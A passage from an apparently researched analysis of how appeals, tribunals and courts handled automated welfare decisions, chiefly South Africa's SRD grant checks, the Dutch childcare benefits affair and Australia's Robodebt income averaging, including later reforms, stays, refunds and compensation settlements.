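A repeat check can correct a wrong refusal if the bank's system was down the first time, or if someone has corrected a database since. The government's lawyers argued in 2026 that people who learn why they were turned down can get the relevant database corrected before they appeal. But the applicant then has to persuade another department to fix its records. Correcting a database also wouldn't help the respondent whose mother sewed clothes. The deposits were really made, so there is no false entry to correct, and the mistake lies in treating them as the account holder's income.

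An appeal is a request for someone to reconsider a decision, so repeating the check on the same data is not an appeal. SASSA could offer the repeat check as a quick way to fix technical faults, provided that people who still disagreed could then present their evidence to a person.

A repeat check also makes appeal statistics even less informative, because it will confirm most refusals whether or not they were right. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants' lawyer told the court that people lodge about a million appeals a month and lose 99 per cent of them, which he called a "massive red flag". He also cited estimates that the databases may wrongly exclude up to 33 per cent of applicants. The 99 per cent refusal rate cannot show whether those estimates are correct.

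### The ruling and the government's appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, took the government to court in 2023 and won in the Gauteng High Court in January 2025 (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). Judge Leonard Twala held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so a one-off gift or a deposit for someone else does not count. He declared the database checks, the bank checks and the requirement to apply online unconstitutional. He thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's databases up to date.

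By then, even the government's lawyers conceded that the appeal, which barred new evidence, was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing. They defended the rest of the system by arguing that this wider appeal would correct any wrongful refusals. Twala struck the word "not" from the regulation, so that applicants "may" submit new evidence. He also pointed out that a better appeal would not be enough, because people who need money for food would still have to wait for the result.

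None of this has taken effect. The Gauteng High Court gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, which normally suspends the original order under South African law. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not given judgment by 25 November, when Damons reported that the government was also delaying its plans for a permanent basic income until the court ruled.

The table sets the two reviewers beside the Australian tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals.

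| | New evidence | Question the rule | Depart from the first result | Order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tribunal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the person appealing |
| Dutch Council of State before October 2019 | Partly, as it normally judged a decision on the facts at the time | Yes, but it kept upholding the rule | Free to, but followed its own earlier rulings | Yes |
| South African grant tribunal | No | No, the regulations bind it | Only if the data have changed | Yes |

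The Dutch court had by far the most power of the three, but as the table shows, this did little to help parents while the court was unwilling to question the rule. In South Africa, the regulations would prevent even the most willing tribunal member from reaching a different answer.

### What deference is for

Reviewers often have good reasons to defer to the original decision. If judges decided cases by their own sense of fairness, parents with the same records would get different results, and those with lawyers would probably do best. Judges who rewrote legislation they disliked would take power from an elected parliament. A system that decides millions of cases also cannot rehear each one.

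A proportionate rule would have given the Dutch judges the consistency they relied on, because anyone can apply the formula in the earlier example and get the same answer. It also treats people more equally, because the all-or-nothing rule put parents with one missing receipt in the same position as parents with none. Following earlier rulings is still a sensible starting point, as long as the court is prepared to reconsider them when they keep producing harsh results. Waiting to do so also creates inequality. Parents who lost in 2012 had claimed under the same law as parents who won in 2019, and the state has been trying to compensate the earlier group ever since. The Raad van State now recommends that judges decide case by case until they have seen enough variety to set a general line, and that they leave room in that line for exceptions.

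Respect for the legislature is a better reason to defer when the legislature has decided the question. Under established Dutch doctrine, judges cannot soften an Act of Parliament for the sake of proportionality if its wording leaves no room to do so. The parliamentary committee thought the judges should have set the Act aside. That radical step turned out to be unnecessary, because the judges could read the same provisions differently. For eight years they had deferred to the tax authority's answer to a question that parliament had left open. When a statute does require a harsh result, a reviewer may have to apply it, but can still tell the legislature about its effects on people.

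Courts can also leave policy to the government without accepting how it treats individuals. Twala found that inflation had reduced the grant's value, but he ordered the minister to produce a plan rather than setting a new amount himself, because judges are not experts in budgeting. On appeal, the Treasury argued that he had still interfered too much in public spending, and put the cost of the changes at between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Even if the Supreme Court of Appeal agrees with the Treasury about the budget, the cost of paying everyone who qualifies is a poor reason for refusing to hear from someone who says they qualify. As the applicants' lawyer argued, a government that wants to pay fewer people can change the eligibility rules openly.

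The Dutch affair weakens the case for deference about facts more than for any other kind. Courts often have to rely on agencies for technical knowledge. But whether a parent paid a childminder in March is not a technical question, and the tax authority had no special insight into it, although it did control the file. The Council of State now wants its judges to examine more critically whether an agency's information is correct and complete, and to look for relevant facts themselves when one side is much weaker than the other.

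The workload is a serious objection to human review in South Africa. SASSA's lawyer told the court that the system has about 15 million people on it and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of a million monthly appeals, the work would take 250,000 hours a month and need around 1,700 full-time staff. Reviewers would also struggle to verify some claims, because anyone could say that a deposit belonged to their mother, and informal payments rarely come with receipts.

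But the checks themselves cause some of the million appeals a month. SASSA tests everyone again each month, so a person who regularly receives money for a relative can fail for the same reason every time. If SASSA accepted an explanation once and recorded it, that person would not need to keep appealing. It could also ask about an unusual deposit before refusing the grant, and have reviewers check only the answers it has reason to doubt.

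## From single rulings to a change in the system

The Australian tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could cancel a debt, but only for the person who had appealed. Everyone else depended on what the department did with the ruling. Between 2016 and 2022, members at the tribunal's first level questioned income averaging in 431 decisions, according to royal commission figures that Kyrou cites. The department carried out the order in each case but kept averaging other people's income until November 2019.

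In 431 of 545 decisions (79 per cent), the member doubted that the debt was accurate, but only some of these decisions held that averaging was unlawful. In the other 114 or so, members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case, and the department treated this minority of decisions as permission to continue. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that these 114 decisions had not considered the legislation and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

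### Terry Carney's ruling of March 2017

Terry Carney, a law professor who had served as a tribunal member for almost 40 years, made one of the clearest of these rulings. The case concerned a debt of A$7,452. The person had not kept payslips, and the department argued that averaging was appropriate without them.

Before deciding, Carney used his power to require the department to answer specific questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

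Carney ruled on 8 March 2017. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes his reasoning in its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), along with the department's internal emails about it. He held that an averaged figure was too uncertain to prove a debt. At most, it could raise enough doubt to justify further inquiries, which Centrelink had the power to make. He placed the burden of proof on the department. In this case it had gathered no evidence, while the person had testified to being out of work for some of the period.

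He sent the case back with a direction that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. The department could still recover any debt it properly proved.

Many successful appeals depend on a document that only one person has, such as a payslip, but Carney's reasoning applied equally to anyone whose debt was based only on an averaged figure.

### What the department did with it

On 24 March a department lawyer, whose job included reviewing lost cases, summarised Carney's reasoning accurately. The lawyer then stated on a standard form that the ruling contained no error of law and involved no important legal or policy principle, and recommended accepting it and carrying it out.

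The two answers are hard to reconcile. If Carney had made no legal error, the department's usual way of raising debts could not prove them, which is an important legal principle. The search for an error of law was also too narrow, because either side could ask for a second merits review if it was unhappy with the first. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch, came close to the point when she wrote in an email that April, "If we aren't appealing then we are accepting the decision is correct". She asked for a better way to get rulings back to the staff who made decisions.

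Her branch was already keeping a list of tribunal losses. The list had four losses from the online system by 27 March and ten by 19 April. One manager warned that leaving one of these rulings uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". But Carney's case was not on the list, because it had come through the manual process and the list covered only the online one. Bundy heard of the case on 27 March and wrote that it needed escalating as soon as possible.

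The department was sorting its losses by the process that had produced the debt, but it needed to sort them by the reason it had lost. It could then have checked whether each reason would also apply to people whose files the tribunal had never seen. A newly found payslip usually affects only one person's case, while a ruling that averaging cannot prove a debt applies to everyone whose debt was based on averaging, whether a computer or an official did the calculation.

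According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, Bundy later told the royal commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling against Robodebt, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. Her point about volume is fair, since at that rate the 431 decisions against averaging would be about one in every 200 that the tribunal made between 2016 and 2022. Senior officials did not need to read the rest, but someone had to pick out the decisions against averaging and send them to a person who could change the method.

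### Why the question went no further

Someone who has just had a debt cancelled has no reason to appeal. Only the department could take the dispute over averaging to the tribunal's second level, where decisions are usually published, and it chose not to. The department, which wanted to keep averaging, therefore controlled whether the objection to it reached a wider audience.

First-level decisions stayed private, so a person with an averaged debt could not look up Carney's ruling and rely on it, and another tribunal member might not know it existed. The department did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. The royal commission thought it should have, because Australian government bodies have a duty to conduct litigation fairly.

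The department's lawyers usually explained decisions not to appeal by saying that the tribunal had made no legal error. In May 2017, a summary prepared for the department's chief counsel added that the second level "would not decide differently" in Carney's case. Advice on another case a year later was more candid. It recommended against a challenge that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Avoiding publicity was therefore part of the reasoning in that case, though one document cannot establish the motive behind every decision not to appeal.

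The law required the secretary, the official in charge of the department, to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. The royal commission found that nobody told the secretary about the adverse ones.

The legal objection did reach the top of the Department of Human Services by another route. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks argued at a public conference that averaging appeared to conflict with social security law, and suggested that someone test it in the Federal Court. Nine department officers had registered for the conference, and one emailed the main points to the chief counsel during the lecture. She sent a summary to the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, who wrote "Noted" on it. The chief counsel did not specifically ask her staff to investigate whether Hanks was right.

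Carney published his criticism in a journal in 2018. His article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice, in August 2018, said that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The royal commission later recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not.

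A department that disagrees with a tribunal can ask a court to settle the matter. The department may sometimes be right. One tribunal member's decision does not bind the next, and an agency facing conflicting rulings has to follow some consistent rule until a court decides. In approving the first Robodebt settlement, Murphy wrote that the government could have avoided the harm by heeding the tribunal or, if it disagreed, by appealing.

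### The council that closed and the members who left

Another body might have noticed the pattern. The Administrative Review Council, whose members included the ombudsman and the information commissioner, advised the attorney-general on how government decisions and appeals were working. The government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt, but Parliament never repealed the law that created it. Gillian Triggs, a member as head of the Australian Human Rights Commission, told Crikey that when she asked why she had heard nothing about meetings, an official replied that the council had not met for a long time and had no plans to.

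The royal commission concluded that the council could have monitored the tribunal's rulings and investigated. The tribunal did not start making those rulings until 2016, so the inclusion of the closure and Robodebt in the same budget is no evidence that ministers closed the council to protect Robodebt from them. Crikey reports that the government presented the closure as part of a wider drive to cut red tape.

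Why tribunal members left is a harder question. Carney ruled against Robodebt five times in 2017, and that September he learned by email that his appointment would not continue. Andrea Treble, who had found flaws in Centrelink's calculations in March, had also left by September. James Walsh, the head of the division that heard these cases, left in 2019.

Crikey presents Carney's removal as punishment, but Holmes found too little evidence to infer that Carney and others lost their positions as part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the scheme. Crikey's own account contains another possible explanation, that the government was replacing members throughout the tribunal with its political allies. That would be a poor way to run a tribunal, but it would not depend on how members had ruled on averaging. Whatever the motive, members who depend on a minister for their next appointment have reason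 to worry that an unwelcome ruling might put it at risk.

### How departments shaped the ombudsman's inquiry

The royal commissioner named the tribunal and the ombudsman's office among four institutions that had failed to hinder Robodebt, according to a summary of her report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The ombudsman's office was investigating the scheme when Carney made his ruling.

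On 30 January 2017 the office sent the Department of Human Services an outline of its planned report. Letting an agency correct factual mistakes before publication is reasonable, but one official told colleagues that they could "effectively co-write" the report, because investigators short of time would copy and paste the department's wording. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

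On 19 February investigators asked the Department of Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging, past or present. A lawyer there found the 2014 advice and told colleagues that it fell within the request, and her manager agreed. Four days later the department sent only the advice from January 2017. The same lawyer had written it in answer to a general question about averaging as a last resort, without details of which income data the department was using or for what period.

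Investigators learned of the earlier warning from a 2015 briefing to ministers, which the other department had given the investigators. The briefing mentioned advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. The investigators asked again, and on 1 March they received the 2014 advice, along with the false explanation that officials had since adjusted the scheme.

The office failed largely because it was misled, though perhaps not only for that reason. Investigators had the 2014 advice for almost six weeks before their report came out on 10 April. They could have asked for evidence of the supposed change or recommended independent legal advice. Instead, they accepted in the report that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held.

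The department then used the report to defend the scheme. When Renee Leon took over as secretary that October, officials cited the ombudsman's finding on accuracy as reassurance in her introductory briefing. No finding would have been better than one that officials could cite as proof of an independent check.

### The 2026 corruption findings

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report. The NACC first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision. As a result, the NACC investigated, holding private hearings on 35 days in 2025, and published its findings in March 2026.

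It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging.
- Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled or tried to mislead the ombudsman in 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, she did this partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first response.

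The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Kathryn Campbell; Annette Musolino, the Department of Human Services' chief counsel; Catherine Halbert, a senior official at the Department of Social Services; and Scott Morrison, a former minister who later became prime minister. It accepted that Morrison had relied on his departments, which had failed to tell him that the final proposal still needed new legislation. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions from its hearings could not be used in a criminal trial and there was not enough other evidence.

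The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had deceived some of the people who were meant to check the proposal. This finding is less critical of some officials than the royal commission's view that nobody closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped.

The investigation covered particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and the department's handling of tribunal rulings was mostly background. Much of that handling was routine. A lawyer filled in a form, a manager kept a list, and the chief counsel left it to her staff to raise any concerns. The commission agreed with many of the criticisms of how Robodebt was run, but stressed that serious maladministration is often not corruption. Punishing dishonest officials would therefore not be enough to make an agency apply a ruling to similar cases, because honest officials following the same procedures could leave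 the fault in place.

### How court cases ended averaging

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, brought the first test case against Robodebt in the Federal Court in early 2019, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department then recalculated her debt as zero. This helped her but threatened the case, because courts decide live disputes and someone who no longer owes anything may not have one.

Deanna Amato sued a few months later. The department dropped her debt as well, but it had already taken her tax refund to pay for it. She could claim interest on that money, so the court still had a dispute to decide. The Solicitor-General advised against averaging that September, and in November the government stopped using the method and consented to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

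*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Prime Minister's statement welcoming the inquiry's report, states that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. Strictly speaking, the court made a declaration by consent about one person's debt, Amato's, so no judge had to decide between competing arguments about averaging. The declaration was still enough to change the system, because the government could hardly admit that averaging did not justify Amato's debt and keep using it to raise others.

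An agency that wants to avoid such a declaration can settle the strongest cases. The A$1.763 billion in unlawful Robodebts averaged roughly A$4,070 for each of the approximately 433,000 people affected. Cancelling the debts of the 100 people with the best legal challenges would have cost around A$407,000, or 0.02 per cent of the total. Each person would have had good reason to accept, since a court case is slow and they might lose. An agency can therefore treat every challenger generously and still keep using an unlawful method on everyone else.

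### The tribunal reforms

The Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, has powers designed with Robodebt in mind. Kyrou, president of the old tribunal and later the first president of the new one, described five changes in a March 2024 lecture, while the legislation was still before parliament. The table lists each change with the weakness it addresses.

| Weakness in the Robodebt years | Change | What it depends on |
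|---|---|---|
| First-level rulings stayed private | The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications | The president recognising that a decision is significant |
| The department could decline to attend | The tribunal can compel an agency to attend and take part | A member choosing to use the power |
| Only the department had a reason to seek a second ruling | The president can send an important case straight to a senior panel | The case not settling first |
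| The tribunal had no duty to report patterns of error | The president must inform ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council of systemic issues the tribunal has identified | Someone in the tribunal spotting the pattern |
| The Administrative Review Council had no funding | The Act re-establishes the council, and the attorney-general must table its reports in parliament | Continued funding |

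The senior panel, called the Guidance and Appeals Panel, consists of the president or a deputy president and one or two other members. It decides the case afresh on all the evidence. Its decisions on important issues normally become "guidance decisions". Other members, apart from judges, must consider these in similar cases but do not have to follow them.

The president can refer a new application to the panel before anyone has decided it, or a party can ask the panel for a further review after a first decision. Further review would have done little about Robodebt, because a person who had won would have had no reason to ask for it, and the department preferred to keep the rulings quiet. The president would therefore have had to pick out a suitable new case.

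Centrelink will still normally not attend first-level hearings. The old tribunal could order it to make written submissions, as Carney did, but could not make it attend and answer questions. Under the new law, a member can require it to do both, and all parties must take part in a case before the panel.

### Would the reforms have exposed Robodebt?

Kyrou said he would like to think that, with these powers, the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. After Carney's ruling, the head of the tribunal's social security area would probably have alerted the president. The president could have told staff to find the next case about averaging, then sent it to the panel, and the department would have had to attend the hearing. The tribunal would then have had to publish the result.

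Kyrou himself raised the main difficulty, which is that the department could have offered the person in that next case a good settlement, and the panel would probably have approved it without ruling on averaging. He answered that the president could have written to ministers and asked the council to investigate at the same time. The department could not have stopped either step by cancelling one person's debt.

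This is a good answer for the council, which can publish findings that ministers dislike, but a weaker one for the letter to ministers. According to Leon's briefing, the minister had supported the department throughout the public criticism of Robodebt, so a private warning from the tribunal might have had no more effect than the earlier legal advice. The council has a weakness too, since its predecessor also existed in law and the government disabled it by withdrawing its funding.

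March 2017 is an ambitious but defensible date. The tribunal would have needed to see the importance of Carney's ruling within about three weeks, and the department's lawyer had read the same ruling and marked it as raising no important principle. Senior tribunal members would have had less reason to overlook its importance, since they had no savings target to protect.

Even then, steps taken in March would not have led to a ruling that month. In the 11 months to May 2024, half of all Services Australia cases at the tribunal took more than 16 weeks. At that pace, a case lodged in late March 2017 would have ended in mid-July if it did not settle, still more than two years before the government gave up averaging.

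Publicity would not necessarily have stopped the scheme. Hanks gave his lecture that same July, in public, with the department's lawyers in the audience, and averaging continued for another 28 months. A panel decision would have been much harder to dismiss than a lecture, because tribunal members would have had to consider it whenever someone appealed against an averaged debt. Kyrou argued that an agency would in effect have to comply with such a decision or challenge it in the Federal Court. But people who never appealed would still have relied on the department to apply the decision to them. The reforms would probably have made the dispute over averaging public in 2017, but it is much less certain that they would have ended the practice that year.

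The law does make it possible to check whether the tribunal is carrying out its new duties. The president's annual report to parliament must summarise what the tribunal did that year to identify systemic issues and tell ministers about them. The council's annual report must describe the issues the president referred to the council, and may describe how agencies responded.

### What agencies learn from losing

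The tribunal can publish and explain its rulings, but agencies still have to act on them. The royal commission recommended that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services each set up a system for alerting senior officials to significant rulings. Neither department had one during Robodebt.

In *Learning from merits review*, published in December 2024, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four agencies use tribunal results. They were Services Australia, the Department of Home Affairs, the National Disability Insurance Agency and Comcare, which handles workers' compensation. Together they accounted for almost 96 per cent of cases lodged with the tribunal in the 11 months to May 2024. Investigators read the agencies' procedures and held 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff.

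The four agencies generally managed ongoing cases well. They met the tribunal's requirements and took an active part in attempts to settle, but they were less good at learning from the results. Only Comcare and the disability agency had an organisation-wide approach to doing so, and none had published one. In many cases the agency only supplied documents and did not attend the hearing. Some treated appeals as a matter for the legal team, of little interest to executives or the staff who made the original decisions.

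Agencies made little use of information about settlements and other cases that ended without a ruling, although a settlement may be the best sign that an agency doubts its own position. If an agency settles every challenge to a certain calculation, those challenges won't raise its overturn rate, and its executives may never hear of the problem.

The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on trends in tribunal results, including settlements, withdrawals and the rate at which the tribunal overturns decisions. Agencies should use these reports to set measurable goals for improvement, and train staff in the tribunal's new powers. They could also identify possible test cases and discuss with the tribunal how to handle them. The Australian Taxation Office has long had a formal test case programme. A funded test case removes some of the pressure on an individual to settle,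 because the agency has agreed that it wants a ruling.

Better reporting will not help if an agency knows about a ruling and prefers its own view. On 23 October 2024, nine days after the new tribunal opened, the Department of Social Services announced that it would use its own interpretation of the law to review debts affected by income apportionment, another disputed way of assigning earnings to fortnights. A tribunal decision that August had cast doubt on the department's method.

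## Stopping harm during a challenge and repairing it afterwards

In October 2024, the Department of Social Services announced that it would keep to its own reading of the law on income apportionment. Services Australia had already stopped collecting around 148,000 debts that the dispute might affect. This was a stay, which pauses the effects of a decision while someone is challenging it and protects people without settling who is right. Redress comes later and corrects the effects of a wrong decision through repayment, compensation, restored status or apology.

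An agency that waits for the result of a challenge before collecting any money has less to repair. If it collects at once and then loses, it can return the money, but it can't easily undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

### When a hearing should come first

In two cases about benefits, the US Supreme Court worked out when a person should get a hearing before the harm occurs. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City let people object in writing before it stopped their welfare payments, but gave them a hearing only afterwards. The court held by five to three that the hearing had to come first. Someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they wait, and the search for food and rent leaves them less able to fight the decision. The hearing could be informal, but people had to be able to speak, because many could not put their case well in writing.

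Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, expected the ruling to backfire. He argued that a government that could not stop payments quickly would investigate applicants for longer before paying them, and would seldom recover money from people who lost their challenges.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits first and hold a hearing afterwards. It weighed three factors:

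- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far a further safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and work that the safeguard would involve

The court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, so Eldridge might have other support. The decision to stop his benefits also rested largely on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper. If he won, he would receive the payments he had missed. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had already lost their home and furniture.

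A court applying the test has to estimate the risk of a mistake. The figures in *Mathews* had the same weakness as those for Robodebt and Medicare Advantage. The two sides could put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which cases they counted.

### One debt deducted from benefits

Suppose the person in the earlier example, who owes nothing but received a demand for A$2,925, is back on a benefit of A$800 a fortnight. The agency deducts A$120 from each payment. She appeals, and the tribunal takes 16 weeks to decide. By then she has lost A$960.

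On the first factor, A$120 is 15 per cent of her income, and she probably has no savings to replace it. On the second, an averaged debt has a high risk of being wrong, and asking the employer for the job's dates would reveal the error. On the third, waiting would cost the agency little. If she did owe the money, a 16-week delay at 5 per cent interest would cost about A$45. The agency might also fail to collect some debts later, but it can intercept tax refunds, and Australian law sets no time limit on recovery.

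The test clearly favours a stay here. The case for one would be weaker if the person had a good salary and the debt had been calculated from their own payslips. Black's objection is also weaker for old debts than for current benefits. A government that keeps paying a benefit during an appeal spends new money that it may never recover, whereas a stay on a debt only delays collection.

Some people would appeal just to put off paying. An agency can limit this by deciding appeals quickly and ending the stay if someone stops taking part in the appeal without a good reason.

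In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that people who thought Social Security had miscalculated an overpayment normally needed only a written review before the agency began deducting the money from their benefits. People who asked the agency to forgive the debt had to get an oral hearing first, because the decision could depend on whether they were at fault and whether repayment would be unfair. A dispute over a debt calculated from averaged income seems to be about arithmetic, so a written review might be enough, provided the reviewer obtained the dates of the job.

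### Collecting Robodebts after the government gave up averaging

After announcing the end of averaging on 19 November 2019, the Australian government kept collecting many of the averaged debts it had already raised. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021) reports the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation of how the agency handled these debts. Services Australia's computer system had no marker for averaged debts, so staff had to open each file and look for signs of averaging, such as identical earnings in consecutive fortnights. They froze a debt only after classifying it as averaged. By the end of February 2020, more than three months after the announcement, they had assessed 96 per cent of the debts.

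Services Australia told Manthorpe that it could not freeze all the Robodebts at once. When someone had several debts, the system pooled them and divided each repayment among them, so a general freeze would also have stopped the collection of valid debts. Manthorpe thought pausing valid debts would do much less harm than collecting unlawful ones. The agency had paused debts across whole regions after natural disasters, and it paused them nationwide in April 2020 because of COVID-19.

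The agency kept collecting from some people even after staff had looked at their file, if it believed they had "agreed" to the averaged figure. Manthorpe pointed out that these people might have confirmed only their annual pay. People with a Robodebt also could not get an advance on their benefit, even after staff had classified the debt as averaged. In September 2020, 5,833 people were still paying off averaged debts by direct debit and similar arrangements, which only they could cancel.

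The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended, in recommendation 18.1, that Services Australia not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it or having it reviewed, unless the law expressly authorises it. This would protect the person in the example above, but in November 2019 it would not have helped the great majority of people with debts, who had never disputed them. When an agency discovers a systemic error, it needs to pause every debt that the error may affect, whether or not anyone has complained.

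### Repaying people who never appealed

On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, without requiring anyone to appeal. People still on benefits received the money in their usual bank account, while former recipients had to confirm their details first. The government returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The two sums evidently overlap, since together they exceed A$1.763 billion, the courts' approximate total for the unlawful debts.

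The independent MP Andrew Wilkie complained in November 2020 that the refunds left out people who had appealed and lost. He described one constituent with debts of nearly A$7,000 and another with debts of A$10,917. He believed "many thousands" of people were in the same position.

Manthorpe's report supports the complaint but not the number. It confirms that the agency had not refunded debts that the tribunal had upheld on the basis of averaging, and recommends that it find a way to do so. This was probably because the refunds relied on the secretary's power to set aside the department's own decisions, which does not cover tribunal rulings. The tribunal accepted averaging in only about 114 decisions, so the group was probably in the hundreds at most. Still, these people had followed the process and were worse off than those who had ignored their letters.

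A larger group also did worse by responding. If someone had sent in payslips and staff had recalculated the debt entirely from them, the debt no longer depended on averaging and did not qualify for a refund. Ms C, whose payslips had cut her debt to A$507.55, would presumably still have owed that sum, while someone with the same work history who never replied would have had the whole amount refunded. The agency could have raised a new debt against that person using proper evidence, but in 2022 the government dropped nearly 200,000 outstanding cases. The minister, Amanda Rishworth, said pursuing them would be expensive and slow, SBS reported.

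### The two Robodebt settlements

The refunds did not cover what people had lost by going without the money. A class action settled in 2021 for A$112 million compensated people for part of that loss. Each person's share depended on how much they had repaid and how long they had gone without it (Services Australia, 2022), so the payment worked much like interest.

The royal commission then published evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled, and two of the people affected sought to reopen the case. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out the resulting deal. The government admitted no liability but agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to run the scheme and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. The compensation included a proposed A$71.25 million for the company that had funded the case. Beach approved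 the settlement on 23 June 2026.

People can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payments proposed in the notice were A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who lost money to an averaged debt, and A$350 to A$1,000 for others who could show some further loss. Individual assessment offers up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience resulting from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for injury, including psychiatric illness. The fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but the first individual payments are not expected until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

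About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is fewer than three in ten of the roughly 433,000 people who had averaged debts, even though the agency had written to those eligible. The automatic refunds reached three times as many people. Some may have thought the payment too small to bother with, but the response was similarly low in the Targeted Compliance Framework, where 15 per cent of people replied to a letter about possible compensation.

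People can also lose compensation if an agency treats a lump sum as income, because it may cut their benefit and other agencies may claim a share. The government promised in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* to change the law so that neither would happen to the new payments.

### Income apportionment

Income apportionment was older than Robodebt's averaging and affected far more people, but its errors were usually smaller. Before December 2020, the law required Centrelink to count wages in the fortnight when a person first earned them. Many payslips covered parts of two benefit fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked. Centrelink split the pay between the fortnights by dividing it equally among the days in the pay period.

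In an invented example, someone earns A$700 in a Monday-to-Sunday week. Their benefit fortnight ends on the Wednesday of that week, and their employer pays them on Thursday of the next week. The last row shows the receipt method, which counts wages in the fortnight when the person received them. The department later adopted this method for cases where nobody knows which days the person worked.

| | First fortnight | Second fortnight |
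|---|---|---|
| True earnings, if they worked Monday and Tuesday | A$700 | A$0 |
| True earnings, if they worked Saturday and Sunday | A$0 | A$700 |
| Income apportionment | A$300 | A$400 |
| Receipt method | A$0 | A$700 |

Apportionment is partly wrong in both cases. The receipt method is exactly right for the weekend worker and completely wrong for the other.

The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment Impact Analysis* estimates that income apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion. The debts are 19 years old on average, and people have fully repaid 97 per cent of them. The median debt is A$330.

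The only way to tell which of these debts are wrong is to check them by hand. Services Australia sampled 970 and found that apportionment had affected about 63 per cent. When staff recalculated the affected debts by the receipt method, about two-thirds went down and one-third went up, and the median change was less than A$100. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the person still owed money.

The agencies had known of the legal problem since October 2020, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. They stopped raising new debts of this kind in mid-2021 but did not pause collection of the old ones until October 2023. They also put about 16,000 formal reviews on hold, so people who had challenged a debt could not get an answer. Some told Services Australia that the unresolved debt had made it harder to get a loan or a job. The department calculated that if each of 160,000 stalled cases reduced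 someone's quality of life by 0.5 per cent, the harm would be worth A$196 million a year. The 0.5 per cent is an assumption, but leaving cases unresolved does harm people, so a stay should pause collection while the challenge goes ahead.

### What the courts decided in Chaplin

Matthew Chaplin received a student benefit in 2014 and 2015 while working irregular hours at a grocery store. He mistakenly reported his pay after tax rather than before tax, and in October 2019 the department decided he owed A$911.98. His weekly payslips showed how many hours he had worked but not which days, and his employer no longer knew the dates. In a case that took almost seven years, the department came to accept that apportionment, the method it had used, was unlawful and proposed the receipt method, which produced a debt of A$806.16, or A$105.82 less.

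*Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) describes how each body that heard the case reached a different view. In January 2024, a tribunal member approved apportionment and rejected the receipt method, the opposite of the department's position. The department asked for a second review. In August 2024, a panel led by Kyrou rejected both sides' approaches and decided that a casual worker earns wages at the end of the pay period, when the employer becomes liable to pay them. The panel set the debt at A$806.16.

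After the department announced that it would not follow the panel's reading, Kyrou used a new tribunal power to send the department a formal notice of a systemic issue, asking why. The department did not have to change its mind. In July 2025 the Full Federal Court also rejected the panel's reading. All three judges held that a casual worker earns wages by doing the work. Two of them accepted the receipt method for cases where the dates are missing, because they thought Parliament could not have intended people who had under-reported their income to gain from a lack of records.

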